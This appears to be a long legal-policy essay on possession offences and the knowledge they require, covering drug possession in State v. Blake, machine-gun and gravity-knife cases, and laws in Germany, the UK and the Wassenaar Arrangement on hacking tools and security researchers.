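Police in Spokane, Washington, arrested Shannon Blake in 2016 while searching a property for evidence of stolen vehicles. At the jail, an officer found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. Blake testified that a friend had bought the jeans second-hand and given them to her two days earlier. She said she had never used methamphetamine and did not know the bag was there, and her boyfriend supported her account.

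None of this stopped the prosecution from proving its case, because it did not have to show that Blake knew about the drugs. The state's supreme court had read the law this way since 1981, partly because legislators had removed the words "knowingly or intentionally" from the model act they were copying. To soften the result, the court had created a defence of unwitting possession, which the defendant had to prove. The trial judge decided that Blake had not proved it and found her guilty of possession, a felony with a maximum sentence of five years and a $10,000 fine. It remains unclear whether she knew about the drugs.

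A majority of the Washington Supreme Court vacated her conviction in February 2021. Justice Sheryl Gordon McCloud wrote that legislatures can create strict liability crimes, but due process prevents them from punishing people who have neither done anything nor had a guilty state of mind. She gave the examples of a letter carrier who unknowingly delivers a package of drugs and a mother whose daughter has hidden illegal pills in her prescription bottle. The unwitting possession defence did not make the law constitutional, because the prosecution still did not have to prove any fault.

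Gordon McCloud relied on three earlier cases. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the US Supreme Court had overturned a woman's conviction for staying in Los Angeles without registering with the city, because she had no reason to know that she had to register. In *Papachristou*, the vagrancy case, the same court had condemned a law that made normally innocent activities criminal. In 1973, Washington's own court had struck down a Seattle curfew under which a person could be guilty merely for being with a child late at night. The court in *Blake* therefore used a vagrancy case to strike down a possession offence, although Dubber had thought that such offences were immune to the objections that defeated vagrancy laws.

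But this possession offence was unusual. The majority said that Washington was the only state that still punished people for having drugs they did not know about. North Dakota, the last other state to do so, had changed its law in 1989. Dubber wrote in 2001 that some states could convict people who did not know they had anything at all, but the case he cited was the 1981 Washington decision, and on the majority's account Washington was by then the only such state.

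Justice Debra Stephens agreed that Blake's conviction could not stand, but thought the court should have read a requirement of intent into the law. The majority replied that it was too late, because legislators had amended the law many times after the 1981 decision without changing the result. The Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* reports that Stephens also said the majority had confused the act requirement with the fault requirement. The two are hard to separate in a possession case because, under the Model Penal Code's test, a person who doesn't know about the drugs hasn't committed the act either.

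The other three justices dissented in full. They found no merit in Blake's constitutional objections and would have upheld her conviction. A defender of their view could say that Blake had a chance to clear herself at trial and did not persuade the judge. That is reasonable if one thinks she was probably lying, but it means that an honest person who cannot prove she did not know about the drugs is convicted of a felony.

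Because the majority struck down the whole offence, the ruling also benefited people who had known what they possessed. In May 2021, for example, prosecutors in *State Of Washington, V. Anthony Paul* (2021) conceded before the Washington Court of Appeals that the trial court should vacate Paul's possession conviction. Estimates of the number of past convictions affected run into the hundreds of thousands. Courts also had to resentence some prisoners and refund fines.

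Washington's legislature responded in May 2021 with a temporary law that made knowing possession a misdemeanour. The first two times someone was caught, police had to refer them to treatment instead of prosecution. In 2023 legislators replaced this with a permanent law that made knowing possession a gross misdemeanour, usually with a maximum of 180 days in jail, or 364 days for people with at least two earlier convictions. The new law encourages treatment but does not require police to offer it before an arrest. Washington therefore stopped punishing people who did not know they had drugs and reduced the penalty for those who did, but knowing possession is still a crime.

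### Drug possession and mass imprisonment

In *Locked In* (2017), the legal scholar John Pfaff argued that drug laws explain much less of the growth of American prisons than critics often claim. Sentences for drug crimes tend to be shorter than those for violence or serious property crime, and possession explains only a small part of the growth. Pfaff blamed much of the growth on prosecutors who became more willing to file felony charges. This is consistent with Stuntz's account, although most of those charges were not for possession.

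Dubber's figure of one in five sentences is consistent with this, because short sentences add few people to the prison population at any one time. Suppose that every year 100 people receive six months for possession and 20 people receive ten years for robbery. Possession accounts for 83% of new sentences. But once the prison population stabilises, it includes about 50 people held for possession and 200 for robbery, so only 20% of prisoners are there for possession. Dubber's figure also includes jail sentences and offences unrelated to drugs.

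Simon thinks Pfaff's critique leaves out most of what drug enforcement does. In his review, he cites Katherine Beckett, Monica Bell and Forrest Stuart, who found that drug arrests more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2006. At the peak, more than a million people a year received supervision, such as probation, for drug crimes, while 400,000 went to jail or prison. The yearly arrest rate rose from 5 to more than 15 per 1,000 black Americans, and from 2.2 to 5 per 1,000 white Americans. These figures include dealing as well as possession, but a drug arrest can mean a search, a night in jail and a lost job even for someone who never goes to prison.

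### The case for drug enforcement

Even some defenders of drug enforcement think that routine arrests achieve little. In *Drug Policing in the 21st Century*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Lehman (2024) explains that arrests work mainly by making drugs more expensive. The most favourable estimate he found implies that 10% more arrests would raise prices by 2% to 3.3%. Regular users probably cut their consumption by only 3% to 4% when prices rise by 10%. On these figures, 10% more arrests would reduce regular users' consumption by about 1%. Lehman warns that the estimates are poor, but they would have to be very wrong for routine arrests to look effective.

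He still opposes decriminalization. He thinks it has probably had almost no effect on overdose deaths on average, so the critics cannot promise that it would save many lives. He wants the police to concentrate on particular drug markets until those markets collapse, act against new drugs before many people use them, and send users to treatment instead of arresting them. A possession offence may help get users into treatment, since some might accept it only to avoid a charge. That supports keeping some penalty for possession, but hardly a felony with five years in prison.

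Much of this evidence is about drugs and would not carry over to other possession offences. Arrests do little to reduce drug use because dealers can replace what the police seize. In a Vancouver study of people who injected drugs, 70% of those whose drugs the police had taken said they immediately got more. The police would do much more good by seizing a rare weapon that its owner could not replace. Addiction also makes it harder to blame someone for keeping drugs than for keeping a gun, and drug users mainly endanger themselves.

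The objection to punishing people who do not know what they have applies to much more than drugs, since a stranger can leave a gun in someone's bag as easily as a packet of methamphetamine. Prosecutors could also use a severe charge for possession of anything prohibited to obtain guilty pleas. Selective enforcement depends more on how many people have the prohibited thing. New York police could make more than 100,000 possession arrests in a year because so many people had something illegal, and officers faced a similar choice about whom to arrest when they stopped people carrying common folding knives. If only a dozen people had the prohibited thing, the police could investigate all of them, though prosecutors would still decide what to charge and what plea to offer.

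## Machine guns and gravity knives, weapons defined by what they can do

Drug laws name substances, and a laboratory can usually settle whether a packet contains one. Some weapons laws instead ban any weapon that can work in a certain way. US federal law treats a gun as a machine gun if it fires more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger. New York used to ban any folding knife whose blade would swing out and lock when someone flicked it. Under laws like these, two objects can look identical even though only one is illegal. Judges in the machine gun cases mostly argued about whether the owner had to know what his weapon could do, while in the knife cases people also disagreed about whether the knife could be flicked open.

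### Staples and his rifle

Harold Staples owned an AR-15, the civilian version of the military's M-16 rifle. An AR-15 normally fires once per trigger pull. The switch that lets an M-16 fire continuously also fits an AR-15, but a metal stop keeps it from turning to the automatic position. When police and federal agents searched Staples's home, they found that someone had filed the stop away and installed M-16 parts. When the agents tested the rifle, it fired more than once per trigger pull. Staples had not registered it, as the National Firearms Act requires for machine guns, and he faced up to ten years in prison. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. He said that it barely worked even as an ordinary rifle and that he often had to eject the spent casings by hand.

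The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Staples even if he did not know his rifle could fire automatically, as long as he knew he had a dangerous device of a type that would alert a person to the likelihood of regulation. The jury convicted him, and he received five years' probation and a $5,000 fine. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to two in *Staples v. United States* (1994).

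The Act does not mention knowledge, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that courts should normally assume Congress wants prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made his conduct illegal. The government relied on an exception for "public welfare" offences. Courts had sometimes dropped the requirement for laws on dangerous goods such as narcotics, because anyone who handles them should expect strict rules and find out what they are. The government said the same was true of guns.

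Thomas disagreed, noting that about half of American homes had a gun and that in most states buying a rifle would no more alert someone to regulation than buying a car. He added that a semi-automatic can become automatic through wear and tear, sometimes without any visible sign. On the government's reading, a person who inherited a rifle and left it in the attic could go to prison because its mechanism had worn. The possible sentence also counted against that reading, since the early public welfare offences had carried only fines or short jail terms.

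Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result and distinguished three levels of knowledge. An owner may know only that he has an object, may also know that it is a dangerous weapon, or may know as well that it has the characteristics that bring it under the law. The trial judge had required the second level. The Supreme Court required the third, which in this case meant knowing that the rifle could fire automatically.

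### Why grenades were different

The government's best precedent was *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about hand grenades under the same section of the Act. The U.S. Supreme Court had held that prosecutors did not have to prove the defendant knew his grenades were unregistered. It thought nobody would be surprised to learn that possessing hand grenades "is not an innocent act".

Thomas replied that the defendant in *Freed* had known he had grenades and was at most ignorant about their registration, whereas Staples said he did not know the fact that made his rifle a machine gun. Thomas accepted that machine guns and sawed-off shotguns are about as suspect as grenades. But a person who thinks he has an ordinary rifle has no more reason to ask about machine gun registration than someone who really has one.

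This distinction matters most when the capability is hidden. The owner of a short-barrelled shotgun can see how long the barrel is, so a knowledge requirement should rarely prevent his conviction. Appeals courts nevertheless disagreed about how broadly to apply the ruling. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1432* reports that several applied it to silencers and short-barrelled guns, while two took a narrower view.

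Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. Congress had passed the original Act in 1934 to take machine guns away from gangsters, and he thought Congress could reasonably presume that few innocent people would have unregistered ones. He also thought the majority was wrong to talk about guns in general. Only about 15% of American guns were semi-automatic, and fewer still were easy to convert. More than 20% of the machine guns that federal agents seized or bought over one 18-month period were converted semi-automatics.

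That figure shows that conversions were a real source of machine guns, but not how many owners didn't know their rifles had been converted. Thomas also doubted that easily convertible guns were a usable category. Both sides assumed that virtually any semi-automatic could be made automatic, so every owner of one might count as having been warned.

### Knowledge of one's own status

Possession can also be illegal because of a fact about the holder. Federal law bars nine categories of people from having guns, including felons and people in the country unlawfully. According to publicdefenders.us, Hamid Rehaif entered the United States on a student visa, lost it after dropping out of school, and later shot two guns at a firing range. The trial judge told the jury it did not have to find that Rehaif knew he was in the country unlawfully.

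In 2019 the Supreme Court reversed his conviction, again by seven votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Court held that prosecutors must prove both that the defendant knew he had a gun and that he knew he belonged to a barred category. In this case Congress had written part of the knowledge requirement into the statute, which penalises anyone who "knowingly violates" the ban.

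Rehaif's mistake was partly about the law, and ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. But in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court treated immigration status as a "collateral" question of law, meaning one separate from the gun ban, so a mistake about it can be a defense. A man who knows he is in the country unlawfully cannot defend himself by saying he had never heard of the ban. But a woman whose parents brought her in unlawfully as a small child may not know her status, and so may not realize the ban applies to her. Justice Thomas, who wrote the opinion in *Staples*, joined the dissent.

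### The English rule

English courts require only the lowest of Ginsburg's three levels. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two defendants had pleaded guilty to possessing a prohibited weapon after the trial judge ruled that liability was strict. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions because it thought Parliament had intended a "draconian prohibition" to control dangerous weapons. The prosecution had to prove that they possessed the object and that it was a prohibited weapon. According to the LCCSA, an association of London solicitors, the prosecution did not have to prove that they knew or even could have known what the object was.

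In 2010, Nasir Zahid's lawyers tried to get around *Deyemi*. He said he had mistaken expanding bullets for bolts. The judges dismissed his appeal but certified a question of general public importance, which was whether the prosecution had to prove that he knew the package contained ammunition or was at least reckless about it. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case. In 2011 the Court of Appeal described the authorities for strict liability as "consistent and numerous".

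Thomas treated a long sentence as evidence that legislators wanted proof of knowledge, but England applies both strict liability and a five-year minimum sentence to many prohibited firearms. The LCCSA reports a 2013 appeal about imported Tasers and stun guns, some disguised as mobile phones. The judges held that a suspended sentence was wrong, even though the offender was 61, of good character and suffering from depression. An importer will usually know what he has ordered, but someone who later finds one of these devices may honestly think it is a phone.

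### The wrist-flick test

New York banned gravity knives in 1958. The German military had issued the original type to paratroopers in the Second World War. The user pressed a button and the blade fell out of the handle and locked, so a parachutist caught in a tree could open it even if injured. After New York banned switchblades in 1954, manufacturers took the springs out of their unsold switchblades and sold them as gravity knives, according to The Village Voice's *How a ’50s-Era New York Knife Law Has Landed Thousands in Jail*.

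Legislators closed this loophole by defining the knife by its function. A gravity knife was any knife whose blade came out "by the force of gravity or the application of centrifugal force" and then locked in place. In the wrist-flick test, a police officer held the closed knife by its handle and flicked his wrist. If the blade swung out and locked, the knife was illegal. The statute did not limit the number of tries, and a state court upheld a conviction where the officer had needed several. New York's highest court held in 2016 that the owner only had to know he had a knife, not that it would open this way.

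Changes in knife design brought many more knives within the definition. Jim Furgal, a former industry representative who often testified at gravity knife trials, told the *Voice* that most pocketknives in the 1960s needed two hands to open. A strong spring held the blade shut, and even a vigorous flick would not move it. From the mid-1990s, companies increasingly sold knives that a worker could open with one thumb. These needed a weaker spring, which also made them easier to flick open. A knife could also become illegal after years of use loosened the screw at its hinge.

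John Copeland, a Manhattan artist, bought a folding knife in 2009 and asked two police officers whether it was legal. Neither could flick it open, so they told him it was legal. A year later, another officer flicked it open on the first attempt and arrested him. The knife had apparently loosened by then, although the officer may also have been more skilled at opening knives this way.

Whether a knife counts as a gravity knife depends heavily on the number of tries. In 2010 the Manhattan district attorney's office examined more than 300 knives from a shop called Native Leather and kept every knife that opened at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a knife has a fixed chance of opening on each flick, independent of the other flicks, and the owner and the officer are equally skilled.

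| Chance of opening on one flick | Owner tries three times and fails each time | Officer opens it within two tries | Officer opens it within ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 10% | 40% |
| 10% | 73% | 19% | 65% |
| 30% | 34% | 51% | 97% |

If a knife opens one time in ten, an owner who tries it three times will probably find nothing wrong, but an officer who tries it ten times will probably get it open. The difference is greater if the officer is stronger or more practised than the owner.

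### Arrests and who bore them

Nobody kept an official count of gravity knife cases. In 2014 the *Voice* used data from several sources to estimate "as many as 60,000" prosecutions over the previous decade. The Appeal's *New York Lawmaker Announces Sweeping New Challenge to Gravity Knife Law* later reported at least 60,000 arrests since 2003. The number is best read as a rough guess, because an upper estimate of prosecutions had apparently become a lower estimate of arrests.

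WNYC's *Tool or Weapon?* (2016) reports thousands of arrests a year, citing the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor defendants. But according to CBS News, Legal Aid data showed only 254 gravity knife prosecutions in Manhattan in 2015. Sixty thousand in a decade would be about 6,000 a year across the city, which is hard to reconcile with the 254 unless Manhattan had a small share of the cases, the 254 left many out, or enforcement had fallen sharply.

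The evidence on race is more consistent. Black and Hispanic people made up 86% of those arrested for knives during stop-and-frisk encounters, in which police stopped people on the street and searched them for weapons. Brooklyn Eagle similarly reported that people of colour accounted for 88% of gravity knife arrests in Legal Aid's caseload for the first half of 2018. These percentages partly reflect whom the police chose to stop and whom Legal Aid represents. The *Voice* also found that, among people caught with knives, police arrested 56% of those who were black or Hispanic and 35% of those who were white. Differences in the knives or the circumstances could explain some of that gap, but how often each group carried knives could not.

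Enforcement also depended on where a person was. The Bronx and Suffolk County, on Long Island, have roughly equal populations and had the same state law, but the Bronx prosecuted more than ten times as many likely gravity knife cases in 2013. A former prosecutor recalled an officer testifying that he sometimes arrested people he found with these knives, sometimes issued them a summons and sometimes let them go.

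Most cases did not end in prison, and the Manhattan district attorney's office said that courts dismissed most of them. But a previous conviction could turn the misdemeanour into a felony. Richard Neal had a utility knife clipped to his jeans when police approached him on the Lower East Side in 2008. He told them about it when they asked what was in his pocket. He said he used it for maintenance jobs, and similar knives were on sale at Home Depot. Because he had earlier convictions, including for burglary and assault, he received six years in prison. The court thought he probably did not know the knife was illegal.

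### Copeland, Cracco and the repeal

Copeland sued, along with Native Leather and an art dealer whom police had also arrested. They argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell which folding knives it covered. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the claim in *Copeland v. Vance* (2018). It treated their claim as an attack on the whole statute, which would fail if officials had applied the law fairly to even one of them. The court found that they had applied it fairly to Native Leather, a knife seller that had made no serious effort to test its knives before 2010. Native Leather also offered no evidence that any of the knives the prosecutors kept had opened only occasionally. The judges therefore never decided whether Copeland had received fair warning.

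They did say that a conviction might be unconstitutional if the knife opened only once in twenty attempts. Under the table's assumptions, the district attorney's ten-try test would detect about 40% of such knives.

The judges were "troubled" by signs of selective enforcement, but held that this did not make the statute vague. A knife either flicks open and locks or it does not, and the officer does not have to decide whether someone is being "annoying", as officers had to under an ordinance that the Supreme Court had struck down. This is true of any single flick, but it is less convincing for a knife that opens on the fourth try, since the officer has to decide when to stop trying.

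Seventeen law professors, including Douglas Husak, supported the plaintiffs. Outside supporters argued that the Constitution forbids strict liability for possessing an everyday object. The court replied that *Staples* had only interpreted a statute, and that Congress could remove the knowledge requirement. An earlier Supreme Court opinion had suggested that strict liability for having pencils or paper clips might be unconstitutional, but the judges in this case wrote that a "knife is not a paper clip". Three years later, in *State v. Blake*, Washington's highest court took a different view of strict liability for drug possession.

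Joseph Cracco, a sous-chef, brought a narrower case. An officer arrested him at Grand Central station in 2013 for carrying a folding knife that he used to open boxes at work. Cracco said the officer needed four or five flicks to open it, which the officer denied. Cracco pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct, paid a $120 fine and then sued for the right to carry the same type of knife. In *Cracco v. Vance* (2019), a federal district judge ruled that the statute was unconstitutionally vague when applied to a folding knife like his that did not open on the first or second try. The judge admitted that this solution was imperfect, because Cracco still could not be sure whether an officer would be able to open his knife within two tries.

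State legislators had already tried to change the law, but the governor had vetoed two bills. In 2016 he objected that the wording of one would confuse the police, but he also called it "absurd" that people could buy work knives openly and then be prosecuted for having them. He had proposed letting tradespeople carry the knives, with a defence for anyone who had no unlawful purpose. In 2019 he signed a bill that removed the ban on gravity knives. The magazine Reason pointed out that the repeal was not retroactive, so shops could still be prosecuted for sales in the previous two years. A New York City ordinance also remained in force.

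### The state's arguments

The simplest argument for both laws is that weapons kill people. An adviser to Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, claimed that knives were involved in more of the city's homicides than guns. But the Village Voice's *Trump’s Immigration Crackdown Sharpens Need To Cut Bogus ‘Gravity Knife’ Law* (2017) cited police data for 2016 that recorded 202 homicides with firearms and 72 with knives. Preventing many of those 72 deaths would still be a good reason for a law, but nobody knows how many involved gravity knives, and an attacker without one could use a kitchen knife. Dan Quart, who sponsored the repeal in the State Assembly, thought it absurd to treat a folding knife as more dangerous than one with a fixed blade.

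The argument is much stronger for machine guns. Automatic fire lets one person shoot many more people in a few seconds, and few owners need it for anything lawful. This is a good reason to ban or register machine guns, but it does not settle what should happen to an owner who thinks he has an ordinary rifle.

The state can reply that owners should test what they buy, and that strict liability gives them a reason to. It is reasonable to ask this of shops. After its agreement with prosecutors, Native Leather began testing its stock, and its owner would not sell a knife if she could flick it open or thought a "stocky man" could. A rifle owner can fire the gun or take it to a gunsmith, though someone who has just inherited one may not think to.

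The argument is weak for people who bought a knife for work. An owner who tested his knife learned that it was illegal if the blade opened, but he learned very little if it stayed shut. Knife Rights, an advocacy group that supported Copeland's case, stressed that an owner's failure to open a knife proved nothing, because the law depended on whether an officer could. The district attorney's office suggested that owners could check from time to time that the screw was tight. That might have helped Copeland, but he had already taken more care than most people by asking the police, and their answer did not protect him.

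The state also worries that guilty people will falsely deny knowing what they had. Thomas thought prosecutors could usually prove knowledge from the circumstances. Anyone who fires an automatic weapon finds out at once what it does, and a conversion may leave visible signs. Staples won the right to have a jury consider what he knew, but a jury could still have disbelieved him after hearing about the filed-down stop and the M-16 parts. Some machine gun owners would escape conviction under this rule, especially if they had never fired the weapon in front of a witness.

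A knowledge requirement would have made the gravity knife law much harder to enforce. Hardware stores sold these knives as tools, and almost anyone could plausibly say that he had never tried to flick his open. But most of these denials would have been true, and the more owners who can truthfully make them, the more innocent people a rule without a knowledge requirement will convict. A legislature worried about lies could instead require recklessness, so that a person would be guilty if he knew there was a real chance his knife would flick open and carried it anyway.

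### Choosing the test

If a legislature bans weapons with specific features instead of defining them by what they can do, manufacturers can design around the ban. For example, after New York banned switchblades, which open with a spring, companies sold knives without springs that opened almost as quickly.

But a functional definition is only as clear as its test. Legislators have to decide who performs the test, how many attempts that person gets and whether anyone may alter the object first. The federal machine gun definition deals with alteration by including weapons that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, though people can disagree about what counts as "readily". In 1975 the US Supreme Court faced a similar problem with a ban on mailing guns "capable of being concealed on the person". It read the law as referring to an average person, so a gun did not fall under the ban just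 because an unusually large man could hide it. New York's courts never adopted a similar average-person standard for the wrist flick used to test gravity knives. Legislators could leave the matter to officers and prosecutors, much as William Stuntz would have predicted.

Even with a clearer test, the law would have needed a knowledge requirement. If it had allowed an average officer exactly two flicks, Copeland would still have been guilty, because his knife opened on the first. But juries would have struggled to apply a knowledge requirement without a clear test. If an owner had once seen his knife flick open on the twentieth try, a jury would have had to decide whether he knew it was a gravity knife without being told whether one success in twenty was enough.

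The Model Penal Code treats possession as an act of receiving or keeping, which also fits badly with capabilities that appear through wear. If someone buys a legal knife and its hinge later loosens, his only possible wrong is keeping it, and he cannot fairly be expected to get rid of it until he has reason to think it has changed. An officer could give him that reason by showing him that the blade flicks open and telling him to repair the knife or hand it in. If police found him carrying it unrepaired a month later, prosecutors would have little trouble proving that he knew what it could do.

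## Hacking tools and security researchers

New York judged a gravity knife by whether its blade would flick open. A legislature that judged software only by what it can do would outlaw many programs that people use to protect computers. A password cracker, for example, guesses passwords until it finds one that works. A company's administrator can run one on her staff's accounts and tell anyone with a weak password to change it, while a thief can run the same program on passwords he has stolen.

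Some defenders also need software that criminals wrote. Companies hire penetration testers to try to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. To learn whether a malicious program would work against those systems, the testers may have to obtain the program and try it.

### Germany's section 202c

In August 2007 Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code. The section prohibits preparing the crime of spying on or intercepting data by making, obtaining, selling, distributing or otherwise giving access to things such as passwords and "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison and is two years in the current text on LexMea, a German legal database. The section does not mention possession, but a person can hardly have a program without making or obtaining it, so researchers objected much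 as they would have to a possession offence.

Germany adopted section 202c to implement the Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty. The treaty requires countries to criminalise dealing in programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, and possessing them with intent to commit such a crime. It exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems. German legislators did not copy that exemption into section 202c, but they did borrow a rule from counterfeiting law that spares people who voluntarily abandon the planned crime and destroy or surrender the tools. This rule resembles the excuse that Husak tentatively proposed.

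Much of the argument was about the word "purpose". The government first told parliament that a program would fall under the offence even if computer crime was only one of its purposes. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, worried that this did not adequately protect well-meaning users. The government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the offence, but it did not change the wording.

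Researchers were not reassured. *Hacker-Paragraph* (2007), a commentary by the law firm Feil Rechtsanwälte, reports that a computer magazine filed a criminal complaint against Germany's IT security agency for promoting a password cracker. The Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, argued that a program has no purpose apart from the situation in which someone uses it. It also said the law would make defensive work harder but barely reduce criminals' access to tools, which they could download from abroad.

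Three people took their objections to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. One managed a penetration testing company that used both dual-use tools and malicious programs from anonymous hacker forums. Another was a Berlin professor who gave his students security tools and let anyone download them from his website. He had heard that a few students had used them to break into other people's computers. The third was an ordinary Linux user who feared that installing a common network scanner was now a crime.

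In *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a panel of the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear the complaints because it thought the law did not apply to what the three complainants were doing. Its reasoning narrowed the offence considerably. A program falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it with the intention that it be used for computer crime. That intention must also be outwardly visible, for example in how the program is built or how its maker advertises it. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough. The judges said that punishing people on that basis would breach the constitutional rule that a crime must be defined in law beforehand.

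The professor and the Linux user had described only tools that could be misused, so neither had a prohibited program. Criminals had probably written some of the penetration tester's software for crime. But to be guilty, he also had to be preparing a crime, and breaking into a client's system with the client's consent is not one. The judges suggested that he keep full records of his procedures and his clients' permission.

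This only partly answers the Chaos Computer Club's criticism. The court looked for a program's purpose in its maker's intentions, which are at least a fact about the past. But two programs that do exactly the same thing can then have different legal status because only one author had criminal intentions, and a user may not know who wrote the program. The intent requirement protects a user who guesses wrong about the author.

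It protects him less if he shares the program. Under German law, it is probably enough that he expects someone to use the program for crime and accepts this. The Bundesverfassungsgericht warned that a well-meaning tester could therefore be guilty if he posted real malicious software on the open internet. The court did not decide whether the professor had accepted his students' misconduct, because the offence did not cover his tools.

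### Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act

The UK instead makes liability depend on the state of mind of the person who deals with the tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, covers any "article", including any program or data, whatever its maker had in mind. It is an offence to make or supply a tool intending it to be used for computer crime, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. It is also an offence to obtain a tool intending to use it for computer crime or to have it supplied for that use.

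The Berlin professor would have faced more legal risk in England. Suppose he gives a network scanner to 200 students, and each independently has a 2% chance of misusing it. There is about a 98% chance that at least one of them will, although any particular student almost certainly won't. Section 3A does not make clear which of these probabilities matters. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider whether a tool has wide legitimate use, and whether the supplier gave it to a vetted group or posted it openly. This guidance probably keeps people like the professor out of court, but they still depend on a prosecutor's judgment. Stuntz thought that this kind of reliance on prosecutors made legislators careless about how broadly they defined offences.

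Section 3A also relies on the rest of the Act to define crime, and the Act makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation, even for a good reason. A hired tester has permission. But suppose an independent researcher obtains a tool to get into a hospital's records without asking, so that she can prove to the hospital that they are insecure. She intends what the Act prohibits, so an intent requirement doesn't protect her. In a debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2025), the Earl of Erroll complained that there is "no defence against being a good guy". He said peers were unhappy with the rule on hacking tools but accepted it because otherwise they could have done nothing about the tools being freely available.

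### The promised UK defence

Researchers have campaigned for years for a defence to fill this gap. A 2022 amendment by Lord Arbuthnot would have protected a tester if the system's owner "would have consented" had they known the circumstances and reasons for the test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Bill Debate* (2022). That would have helped the researcher at the hospital, though she would have had to guess whether the hospital would consent. Later amendments to other bills also failed. In February 2026 MPs withdrew two more after ministers gave assurances about their plans, according to the pro-reform CyberUp Campaign's *Latest News*.

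Those plans date from December 2025, when the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025) reported the pledge. The government included reform in the King's Speech in May 2026, as part of a National Security Bill.

The safeguards may make the defence very narrow. According to unnamed sources briefed on the plans, cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a vulnerability, so they could not confirm it was real, though system owners often want proof before they act. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people in a workforce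 of nearly 70,000 hold it. They would also have to run each test personally, so it is unclear whether researchers who use AI agents would be covered.

These proposals were leaked, and the Home Office said it was still refining them and had to balance research against national security. Ministers are reportedly worried that a broad defence would give malicious people legal cover, and a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) warned against letting people with malevolent intent "get off". Industry representatives reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no such trouble with prosecutions. This is some evidence against the ministers' worry, although it comes from people who want the change.

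CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still described the bill as "forthcoming" at the end of July 2026, and ministers do not appear to have introduced it since, so British researchers have no new defence for now. A similarly named law, the National Security (State Threats) Bill, received Royal Assent on 8 July 2026, but MI5 (2026) describes it as a set of powers against people who act for foreign states.

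### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Export rules produced much the same dispute. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export each will control. Companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and in December 2013 the members added controls aimed at this trade.

The controls defined "intrusion software" mainly by what it does, as software designed to avoid a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its protections, and either to extract or alter data or to make a program run instructions from outside. They covered the systems that generate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Security researchers often exchange something very like that technology when they explain to each other how attacks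 work.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required licences for exports to every country except Canada. Under American export law, showing technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as an export. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore have needed a licence to tell the company enough to fix it. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. After many similar objections, the department abandoned the draft, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate.

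In December 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. The United States adopted its own narrower rule in 2021.

These were trade controls, so nobody needed a licence to keep a program on their own computer. The criticism that possession offences punish a status hardly applies, because sending something abroad is clearly an act. But researchers do much of their useful work by sharing what they find, often across borders and in a hurry. A licensing rule can obstruct that sharing more than a possession ban with a well-drafted intent requirement would. The objection about lawful work applies to any rule that covers what defenders do, even if the rule doesn't restrict possession.

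Unlike the leaked UK plans, the 2017 exemptions also protect anyone engaged in disclosure or incident response, accredited or not. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the British government, told The Record that tying a defence to certifications would "criminalise the individual, not the act". Her objection is close to the old complaint that possession offences punish status.

### Possessing information with a reasonable excuse

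Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 has a broader defence. The section criminalises collecting or possessing information of a kind likely to be useful to a person committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The prosecution does not have to prove any terrorist purpose, but a defendant who had a reasonable excuse is not guilty.

The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, interpreted the section in *R v G* (2009). G was a prisoner with a serious mental illness who had collected material on explosives and bomb-making. According to the evidence, he wanted to annoy the prison staff, who he believed were provoking him. The Court of Appeal had thought his illness might help give him a reasonable excuse.

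The Lords disagreed. They held that an excuse must be objectively reasonable, and that wanting to antagonise prison officers was not a reasonable excuse, even if illness explained why the defendant wanted to. Having a purpose other than terrorism is not enough either, so a safe-breaker who studies explosives to open safes has no reasonable excuse.

They also limited what the prosecution could treat as prohibited information. The information must be likely to give practical help to a terrorist and must by its nature call for an explanation, so a train timetable would not count even if a bomber might use one. The defendant must also have known that he had the document and what kind of information it contained. Because of these requirements, most people do not have to offer an excuse.

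A defendant charged under section 58 has to produce only enough evidence to raise his excuse as an issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Another section of the Act sets this rule, although the wording of section 58 suggests that the defendant must prove the excuse. A chemist, for example, might produce her employment contract and research notes. If the jury is unsure whether she was doing research, it must acquit her.

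The weakness of a "reasonable excuse" defence is that a person may not know in advance whether a jury will find their excuse reasonable. Parliament reduced that uncertainty in 2019 by specifying that journalism and academic research count as reasonable excuses, though a hobbyist still has to rely on the general wording.

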